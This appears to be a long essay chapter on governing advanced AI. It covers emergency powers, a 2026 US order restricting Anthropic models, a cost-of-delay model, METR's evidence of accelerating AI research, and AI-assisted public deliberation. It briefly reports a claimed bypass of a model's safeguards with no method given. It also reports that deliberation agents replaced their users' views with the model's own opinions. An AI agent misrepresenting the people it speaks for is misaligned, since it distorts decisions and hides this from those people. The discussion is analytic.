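In Israel, the Knesset can renew the state of emergency each year, and the government can make emergency regulations that last three months unless extended. *Permanent Emergency* finds that renewal has become routine, although the Supreme Court has restricted the regulations. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president, who benefits from the emergency powers, continues it. The emergency President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force 45 years later.

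A deadline therefore seems to do little by itself. Legislators may renew a power because they need it, or because they fear being blamed if something goes wrong after it lapses. The same fear would probably make them reluctant to let temporary AI restrictions lapse.

### Two provisional constitutions

South Africa replaced a temporary constitution on schedule. In 1993, before the country had ever held an election open to all adults, negotiators from 26 political groups agreed on an interim constitution to end white minority rule. It took effect with the first such election in April 1994. The new parliament then had two years to adopt a permanent constitution by a two-thirds majority. If members had failed to agree, the matter could have gone to a referendum and then to a newly elected parliament. They passed the text in May 1996, and it took effect the following February.

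The negotiators did settle some things for good. They wrote 34 principles that the permanent constitution had to respect, and assigned a new Constitutional Court to check that it did. The court rejected the first version in September 1996 and approved an amended one in December. The principles reassured the white minority, which might otherwise have refused to give up power. A small, largely unelected group thus imposed lasting limits on an elected parliament, but those limits helped make the election possible.

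West Germany's constitution was meant to be provisional, but it is still in force. Sixty-five delegates from the state parliaments wrote it in 1949 and called it a "Basic Law" rather than a "constitution" because they expected the country to reunite. It was to lapse when the German people freely adopted a constitution, but it set no deadline and required no particular body to start work on one. When reunification came in 1990, the East German states joined the existing system.

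Few Germans now regret that the Basic Law has lasted longer than planned, because it has worked well and legislators have amended it many times. But the delegates of 1949 could not have known how well it would work, and the people who govern under a provisional AI constitution might make amendment much harder. South Africa's approach would be safer for AI because it set a deadline, required an elected body to meet it, and included a procedure in case that body failed.

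### Nineteen days in June

The US government's restrictions on Anthropic in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received an order to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

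*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes competing accounts of why the government intervened. According to David Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyberweapon, and Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Both accounts come from people with an interest in the dispute. If Sacks was right, the government probably prevented serious attacks with only modest disruption, but if Anthropic was right, hundreds of millions of people lost a useful tool for no good reason.

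On 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that Commerce had relaxed the controls, and by 1 July Fable 5 was available worldwide. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

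Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but had never applied one so broadly. For this letter, Commerce cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that for years Commerce had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether such use is an export, since a user who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or source code.

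The table compares the order with the limits that a law on temporary powers might contain.

| Possible limit | What happened in June |
|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Lutnick named only two models but restricted every foreign user in the world |
| Expiry date | The controls eased after negotiations, when Lutnick was satisfied |
| Stated reasons | Anthropic received no details of the security concern in the letter |
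| Second opinion | Commerce made its own assessment but held no review with other departments |
| Publicity | The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on 16 June |
| Courts | A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June |
| Legislature | Members of Congress questioned an official in July |

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the law required no review by other departments. Some secrecy was also defensible at first, because publishing a way around the safeguards could have helped attackers. That risk justified withholding the technical details for a while, but not letting one official decide how long the restrictions would last.

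The 19-day restriction also helped to create a lasting system of informal permission. On the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to use against those that did not cooperate voluntarily. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the government finished its framework for reviewing new models in August but had still not published it in October.

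In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress accepts that the original order may have been legitimate but worries that secret approval invites abuse. An administration could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party. The Center wants Congress to let presidents restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional power to overrule the restrictions.

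Ackerman's schedule would give such a law definite dates. Lutnick could still have sent his letter on 12 June, but Congress would have had to vote by about 19 June to keep it in force. Temporary permission to train a successor system would be harder to design, because once the permission lapsed, a company that had finished a more capable model could still keep what it had learned. The law would have to grant permission in stages and require a new vote before the company used that model to develop the next one.

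## What delay costs

All four positions involve a tradeoff between time and agreement. Choosing between them requires some idea of what is lost by waiting a month, and there is little evidence on that.

### How many people should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed a similar trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. A person choosing the rule would want to minimise the sum of two costs.

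External costs are the harm a person expects from other people's decisions. They are highest when any single member can act for the whole group. In a town where any resident can order road repairs and everyone pays through property taxes, residents will order far too many, because each pays only a small part of the bill. External costs fall as more people have to agree and reach zero under unanimity, since nobody would knowingly consent to their own harm.

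Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. If only a few members must agree, the others can ignore anyone who demands too much and turn to somebody else. When nearly everyone must agree, they can't do this, so each member gains by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock also count the good deals lost when bargaining fails.

If reaching agreement took no time or effort, everyone would choose unanimity. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that only these decision costs can justify anything less. People who want a small group to decide therefore have to show that a larger one would need a lot of time or effort to agree.

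The best rule also depends on what is being decided. If a decision could take away people's existing rights, external costs stay high until nearly everyone agrees, so slow bargaining may be worthwhile. For example, a zoning board may need the consent of almost all the neighbours before it changes how an owner can use a plot of land. Choosing an alignment target that settles whom every later system obeys is closer to this kind of decision than a two-week ban on releasing a model is.

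Buchanan and Tullock distinguish a rule that lets anyone act from a rule that puts one person in charge. A single road commissioner would order fewer needless repairs than a town where any resident could order them. Ten AI companies that can each train a dangerous model are like the residents, so a single regulator with power over all of them could reduce the danger without consulting the public. This helps the case for small groups, but it supports one authority over the companies rather than freedom for each company to decide.

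*The ambiguity of determining the optimal majority* (2026) shows that, with differently shaped cost curves, the lowest-cost rule can lie at an extreme rather than be a compromise, or two rules can tie. A treaty among half the states able to sabotage an AI project might be such a case, because the talks would take a lot of time and effort and any state left out could still attack.

### A simple model with time

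Buchanan and Tullock's curves show how costs change with the number of people who must agree, but not what a rival does while those people talk. A simple model can add this, though all its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a decision made at once causes an expected loss of L, through mistakes and resistance. After t months of deliberation, the expected loss is L·exp(−t/τ). The parameter τ (tau) measures how slowly deliberation works: after τ months, about 63% of the original loss is gone. Each month of delay costs c. The total is then

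L·exp(−t/τ) + c·t

The first weeks of deliberation remove the most loss, and later weeks remove less. Deliberation should continue until another day removes only as much loss as a day of delay costs, which happens at

t = τ·ln(L/(cτ))

If the calculated deliberation time is negative, it is best to decide at once. If it is longer than the lead, deliberation has to stop when the lead runs out.

| Case | L | τ | c | Best duration in months | Total loss |
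|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay is cheap | 20 | 2 | 1 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Delay is costly | 20 | 2 | 5 | 1.4 | 16.9 |
| Delay is very costly | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| The decision is mostly reversible | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Delay is costly but deliberation is twice as fast | 20 | 1 | 5 | 1.4 | 11.9 |

With L at 20 and τ at 2, deliberation at first reduces loss by 10 a month. If delay also adds 10 a month (c = 10), deliberation isn't worth starting. Below that level, doubling c shortens the best duration by about 1.4 months. When c is 5, deliberating twice as fast leaves the best duration unchanged but cuts the total loss from 16.9 to 11.9.

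In this model, a company whose lead is too short for a full consultation should still hold a shorter one. If each month of delay does little harm but the lead is only three months, the company has to stop deliberating before the ideal 4.6 months. Its total loss is then 7.5, compared with 6.6 at the ideal length and 20 if it decides at once. Even one month of deliberation would reduce the loss to 13.1.

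The result depends on deliberation helping from the first day, but a citizens' assembly may produce nothing useful until its last weekend. Suppose an assembly takes three months and removes 90% of the loss, but only when it finishes. With c at 5, the total loss, including delay, is 17 if the assembly finishes, compared with 20 for deciding at once and 25 if the assembly is abandoned after one month. An organiser who expects an interruption therefore shouldn't begin.

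The model also does not account for who suffers each loss. Outsiders bear much of L, while a company bears much of the loss from falling behind. If its executives count only a quarter of L, they will stop deliberating too soon, even if they are honest about the harm from delay. When delay does little harm, they will stop after 1.8 months instead of 4.6.

The model makes three other simplifications that matter. It treats the loss from delay as constant, but a real company might lose little until a rival caught up and then lose a great deal. It assumes that deliberation always helps, but a real assembly could be misled. It also assumes that people must choose between talking and acting, but they could start talking months before the decision was due, when they would lose almost nothing by it. Finally, the model gives no weight to a right to be consulted, so someone who believes in that right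 would deliberate for longer.

### How much changes in a month

How fast AI improves is one influence on c. METR tracks this with time horizons, where a model's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. At that doubling rate, horizons would grow to about 2.4 times their length while citizens deliberated for 4.6 months, from 27 hours to about 65.

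The same proportional increase in time horizon can be much harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people thirty minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. The leading models had passed this easier range by March 2025, so the finding gives little reason to discount their recent progress.

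A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are discouraging for a company that hopes to hand conceptual safety research to AI systems soon.

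Companies' own records also suggest shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon was 33 times the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times the one in Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark task, and much of it has no clear test of success.

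### What METR found at Anthropic

METR assessed the pace of progress inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

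The main measure was an index of benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

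METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose which of its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report, which would at least let some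 elected politicians judge between those interpretations.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's best estimate was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. A factor of two was part of the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Politicians who relied on the public version would have thought they had more time than the private version suggested.

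To double the pace of AI progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra reasons that progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows as before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, researchers must work roughly four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that they must work ten times as fast. By the same reasoning, a limit on computing power would slow progress even if AI made researchers faster still.

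Whether acceleration shortens the leader's lead depends on whether its rivals speed up too. Suppose two companies start level, and one then works at twice the other's pace for six months. It makes a year's progress at the old pace, while its rival makes six months' worth. The leader could then pause for six months before the rival caught up. But if the rival also doubled its pace at that point, it would catch up in three months. METR's evidence comes from one company, so it can't show whether rivals are speeding up too.

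### How far behind the rivals are

The easiest gap to measure is between closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

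Such estimates are unstable. In October, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had given Kimi a score of 55, three points below the best closed model and above three other leading ones. By 4 December, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Estimates also depend on the choice of test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing models from different periods on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

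Lead time depends on how long Moonshot would need to reach today's best score. Raschka's method measures how long Moonshot took to reach an old score, so even a perfect measurement of this gap would not give the lead time. If the leading companies made the last 93 days' progress at twice Moonshot's pace, Moonshot would need about 186 days to do the same.

The best models may also be secret. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when the data include unreleased models. A company that holds back its strongest model for three months looks three months closer to its rivals than it is. Rivals can hold models back too, so the error could go either way. Leading companies also give their own AI systems far more computing power than customers can buy, and a rival with fewer chips would get less research out of an equally good model.

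A rival state's capabilities are even harder to assess. Moonshot's public models show little about what the Chinese government could do with several companies' researchers and chips, or with stolen American weights. Comparisons of open and closed models also don't show how far the leading company is ahead of other American companies with closed models. A figure of 93 days is therefore poor grounds for telling a legislature that it has exactly three months.

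### Benefits that arrive late

Delay would do harm even without rivals. If a successor system would help develop a cancer drug, people the drug could have saved will die waiting for it. These patients are outsiders too, and a deliberation limited to the dangers of AI leaves them out.

How much a delay in discovering a drug harms patients depends on whether its clinical trials are just long or also backlogged. If trials take six years, discovering the drug a month later still means that patients get it a month later, because the trials start a month later. But if more drugs are waiting for trials than hospitals can test, another month without new discoveries may not harm patients.

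A delay to successor systems would also leave existing models available. Doctors and engineers could keep using them and learn to use them better in the meantime. Such a delay would therefore do less harm than the June 2026 order, which led Anthropic to switch off models that people already relied on. People can also miss out on a technology's benefits after it is ready. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

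In the simple model, c combines these lost benefits with the danger from rivals. Suppose each month of delay adds 1 to c in lost benefits and 4 in danger from rivals, so c is 5. An enforceable agreement between rivals would remove the danger and reduce c to 1. The best duration for deliberation would then rise from 1.4 months to 4.6, but deliberation still shouldn't go on indefinitely because delay would still mean lost benefits.

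### Whether the window is short

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They want to reform slow institutions, for instance by finding faster ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet.

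If AI is adopted slowly, governments have more time to decide how it should affect hospitals, courts and jobs. They can watch the first uses, correct mistakes and consult the public as they go. But slow adoption, like slow procurement, adds little time for choosing an alignment target.

Kapoor and colleagues' doubts about recursive self-improvement bear more directly on that choice. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of frontier agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced. If AI still needs people to choose research directions and recognise good work, those people will limit how fast each model can lead to the next.

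METR's finding of doubled progress is compatible with this, because most of its evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. A company might double its pace by automating coding and experiments while people still did the rest. If the pace stayed doubled, two years' progress would take one year, which leaves time for some public deliberation. The time available shrinks to a few months only if the acceleration keeps compounding. METR found no bottleneck, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously but doesn't show that compounding will continue.

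Slow institutions can also make deliberation slower. If τ in the simple model is 6 months instead of 2, and L is still 20, the best duration rises to 7.2 months when delay costs 1 a month. When delay costs 5 a month, deliberation reduces the loss too slowly to be worth starting.

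## How quickly broad deliberation can be done

A citizens' assembly may meet for only ten days and still take more than two years to change anything, because organizers have to recruit and brief the members beforehand and a legislature or the voters have to act on the recommendations. The table lists these stages separately for four processes. Preparation runs from the first official step to the opening session, and adoption runs from the closing session until the result became binding.

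| Process | Participants | Preparation | Discussion | Adoption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia convention, 1787 | 55 delegates from 12 states, then elected conventions in the states | 8 months | 4 months | 9 months | The US Constitution |
| San Francisco conference, 1945 | About 850 delegates from 50 countries | 8 months | 2 months | 4 months | The United Nations Charter |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 99 citizens and a judge, then the voters | 4 months | 5 months | 17 months | Repeal of a constitutional ban |
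| Taiwan's assembly on online fraud, 2024 | 447 citizens | A few weeks | 1 day | Under 4 months | A law against online fraud |

In the first three cases, discussion took less than a fifth of the time. Even if the delegates in Philadelphia had agreed on everything on the first morning, the Constitution would still have taken 17 months. So a tool that only speeds up discussion saves less time than one might expect.

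Adoption was slow partly because that was when most people had their say. The 55 men in Philadelphia met in private. State conventions then argued over the text for months, and critics won a promise of amendments, which became the Bill of Rights. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee spent the autumn of 2017 reviewing the assembly's recommendations before the government called a referendum. About two-thirds of voters approved the change in May 2018, and court challenges delayed it until September. Skipping adoption would have saved the most time in Ireland, but it would have left the decision to the assembly's hundred members.

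Irish voters had also been arguing about this part of their constitution since 1983, so the assembly's members were already familiar with the positions and had decades of experience with the existing law. An assembly considering whom a successor AI system should obey would start with much less familiarity and experience.

Taiwan's process was far quicker. Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time, describes it in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*. The government sent text messages to 200,000 people, and anyone could help set the agenda on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements but cannot reply to them. In March 2024, 447 citizens who together resembled the population met online at 44 virtual tables. AI systems transcribed the discussions and combined the proposals as people made them. One proposal was to make platforms liable for the full amount people lost to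 scams. More than 85% of the citizens supported the final package, and parliament passed a law in July.

Tang promotes such methods around the world and has reason to present them favourably. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so the assembly may have shaped the law more than it caused it. The question was also narrow and the goal uncontroversial. At the other extreme, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes an American consultation on how to allocate donated kidneys that took 20 years, though doctors and patient groups praised the result.

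Organisers can save time without any AI by doing the slow parts in advance. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019, so it does not have to design a new institution for each question. Tang suggests that AI developers could commit in advance to adopting a code of conduct written by an assembly, if the assembly met agreed standards. That would shorten adoption from months to days, at least for rules that a company can change by itself.

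### Asking the public how AI should behave

Two leading AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The two organisations recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used the online platform Polis to write 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes.

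The researchers kept 275 of the statements, after removing duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. To reward agreement between the groups, the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off was roughly 0.72, so a statement with 90% support in both groups would pass with a score of 0.81, while one with 95% in one group and 70% in the other would fail with about 0.67.

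Anthropic trained one model on the resulting "constitution", or list of principles, and another, otherwise the same way, on the company's own. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's list explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other declined to answer.

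This was an experiment, and Anthropic kept the final say over the models it sold. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its 79-page constitution of January 2026 does not mention the experiment, an omission Abiri criticises in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). He thinks the new document is serious and thoughtful but argues that these qualities give Anthropic no democratic authority. He treats the 50% overlap as 50% divergence, which may overstate the disagreement, because a principle missing from one list, such as flexibility towards disabled people, need not conflict with anything on it.

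Participants did not face most of the harder choices. Huang and colleagues concede that participants never had to decide which principle should take priority when two conflict, which left that to the model. The researchers also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot in 2023 had no way to do so. AI agents can now send emails and use websites, so they could report it, and people would probably disagree much more about whether they should than about whether a chatbot should be respectful.

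OpenAI tried a different method two years later. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models' behaviour. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Their disagreements with it were mostly about political and sexual content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

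Researchers, and in some cases an AI model, turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants* lists clearer wording on political content among the changes OpenAI adopted, and erotica and tailored political content among those it did not. OpenAI had a serious reason for caution about tailored political content, since somebody could use it to manipulate voters on a large scale. Participants judged one answer at a time, so they had no occasion to consider that risk. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI also warns that public input is less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in its hierarchy. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company is still investing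 in this kind of public feedback.

A company can ask a thousand people for their views and train a model on the answers. But participants in the two exercises had little or no chance to answer each other's arguments, so neither was inclusive deliberation in the full sense. Neither company asked whether it should build a successor, or who should be able to give that successor orders.

### An AI mediator

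The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to speed up the discussion itself. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that legitimate decisions come from people exchanging reasons as equals.

Each member of a group of up to five writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines those predictions to pick the most promising ones. Members then rank these themselves, criticise the winner and rank a set of revised versions. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

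*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports results from 5,734 participants in Britain. They had a modest preference for the machine's statements over those of people acting as mediators, choosing the machine's about 56% of the time, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. Many participants came from a crowdsourcing website with few users over 65, but results were similar in a sample that matched the British population.

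Tessler and colleagues found that the system's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion, and that its revised statements gave minority views somewhat more than their share.

The machine writes its statements in seconds, while human mediators need several minutes. The time saved matters little for five people, but no human mediator could read and reconcile a thousand opinions at once. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table. It would then do the same for clusters of ten tables, and finally for the ten clusters. If every layer took 15 minutes, a thousand people would need 45 minutes, and a million people, in six layers, 90 minutes.

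Nobody has shown that this works, and the arithmetic doesn't include the time people need to learn about the subject. A statement that has to satisfy a million people may also be too bland to guide anyone. For example, "AI should benefit everyone" would probably pass all six layers without helping a company choose an alignment target.

Tessler and colleagues list other limitations of their system. Participants never speak to one another, which may make them more candid but gives them little chance to build trust. The system does not check whether opinions rest on accurate information. It also depends on people reporting their views sincerely, and someone with a stake in the result might exaggerate to pull the statement their way. We don't yet know whether people would behave as well with real political power at stake as they did in an experiment.

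*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An assembly on AI that used AI facilitation could therefore lose many of the people whose objections it most needed to hear.

### Deliberation without the people

Human participants still have to read, think and write, which limits how much a mediator can speed up deliberation. More radical proposals would have AI do the deliberating too.

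In March 2023, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed what he called simulated deliberative democracy. Panels of citizens would debate questions of value with help from AI tools, and organisers would record everything. Developers would train a language model on the recordings until it could simulate a panel's debate. When a new question came up, the model could produce the conclusion a panel would probably have reached.

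A model trained on recorded citizen debates could save time because the debates happen in advance. Citizens could debate during 2027, and a developer facing an urgent decision in 2028 could consult the model that afternoon. Developers could test the model by keeping some debates out of its training and checking whether it predicts their outcomes. Real panels don't always agree with each other, so the model would only need to match a panel's outcome about as often as a second panel would.

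Such a test is most reliable for questions that resemble the recorded ones. An intelligence explosion would raise questions that no panel had considered, and the simulation might answer them wrongly without anyone noticing. Panels also change their minds when they learn new facts, and a model trained on past debates cannot reliably predict how they would react to facts that emerged later.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents could speed up democratic feedback by representing people and negotiating with each other in real time, for example over limits on shared infrastructure. The agents would need to know more than people's preferences, because a ranking of options would not reveal, for example, that someone asking for health advice wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to give AI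 systems "thick models of value", which are structured accounts of what people value and why. An agent that knew a person's reasons could apply them to a situation the person had never thought about. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

A simpler version of AI representation is already running in public. Low, Duys and colleagues built a website, described in *Habermolt* (2026), where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views and then joins debates on the user's behalf. Agents propose statements and rank each other's, and the highest-ranked statement becomes the group's position. Users can correct anything their agent has done. By May 2026, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

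The results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to leave an agent to it:

- Agents that worked from their notes alone produced opinions more like each other's than agents that first interviewed their users on the topic. On a measure where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.745 against 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 unattended opinions opened with the same phrase.
- Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.
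- Only 8 of 91 users had ever corrected an opinion.
- The statements that agents ranked highest were vague. Two AI judges gave them an average of less than 2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them.

The agents seem to have filled the gaps in their knowledge of their users with the language model's own opinions. The evidence is limited, since only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic and users of an experimental website are unusual. Some users may have agreed, but if they rarely check what their agents do, nobody would know. Thicker models of value might help, although the finding about longer notes suggests that just storing more information would not.

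### Whether this is still deliberation

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support using AI to translate, summarise and find points of agreement, but not to think on people's behalf. They hold that people have to take in other perspectives, revise their beliefs and reach a reasoned compromise, and that this work "cannot be compressed" without losing what makes deliberation valuable. In their view, an AI system that produces agreement without human discussion also doesn't create the conditions that would make the agreement binding on anyone.

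Tang similarly compares letting AI make all our decisions, even good ones, to sending robots to the gym to exercise for us. We would get no stronger, however much the robots lifted.

Comparing a simulated assembly to using a forklift to lift weights at the gym works if the purpose of deliberation is to make people better citizens. People also lift heavy things to move them, and a forklift can do that for them. A simulated assembly could likewise replace a real one if participation mattered only for its results, but not if people have a right to a say, because accurately predicting what someone would have said is not the same as asking them.

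Another reply is that a real assembly also leaves out nearly everyone. The Irish assembly had 99 citizens in a country of almost five million, and the other millions learned nothing from its weekend meetings. Low and colleagues point out that all representation means letting someone else take part for you. But reporters could question the Irish assembly's members, and voters made the final decision in a referendum. A simulation of the assembly would have had neither people to question nor a referendum unless its organisers added them.

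The claim that deliberation cannot be compressed is also partly factual, and it allows for more speed than it seems to. Participants in a deliberative poll, the method behind much of the evidence that discussion changes minds, typically meet for a single weekend. If that is the minimum, deliberation can be done in days rather than years. Some changes of mind may take even less time. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments moved closer together within 15 minutes, though it is unclear how long that lasted or whether they would have moved on a question that mattered more to them. Enríquez and colleagues themselves describe an experiment in which an AI system asked people to spell out arguments for their views, without adding any information. People's positions became less extreme, and they felt just as much in control as people in the other conditions.

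Another criticism of the Habermas Machine concerns its goal more than its speed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which discussion does not have to aim at consensus. A group that discovers exactly why it disagrees may have deliberated well. This matters for successor systems because a vague consensus could hide a dispute about who will control them. Tessler and colleagues reply that a mediator could just as well state where the group agrees and differs, and leave the differences to a vote.

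The value of a simulated panel also depends on the alternative. If a company's executives would otherwise decide alone over a weekend, a simulated panel might at least raise an objection they had missed. But they might then describe their decision as democratic. Low and colleagues warn that agents which misrepresent their users could distort decisions while seeming to show wide participation, and that the people affected might never find out. It is therefore safer to use a simulation as advice, and publish its errors, than to treat it as a substitute for consent.

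### Who controls the tools

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, and many of the most capable language models come from the companies whose plans an assembly would have to judge. Such a company could influence the result without falsifying votes. If its model drafts the statements that people choose between, and none of the drafts mentions halting a training run, participants may never vote on a halt. If its model answers their questions about risk, the answers can make the risk sound remote.

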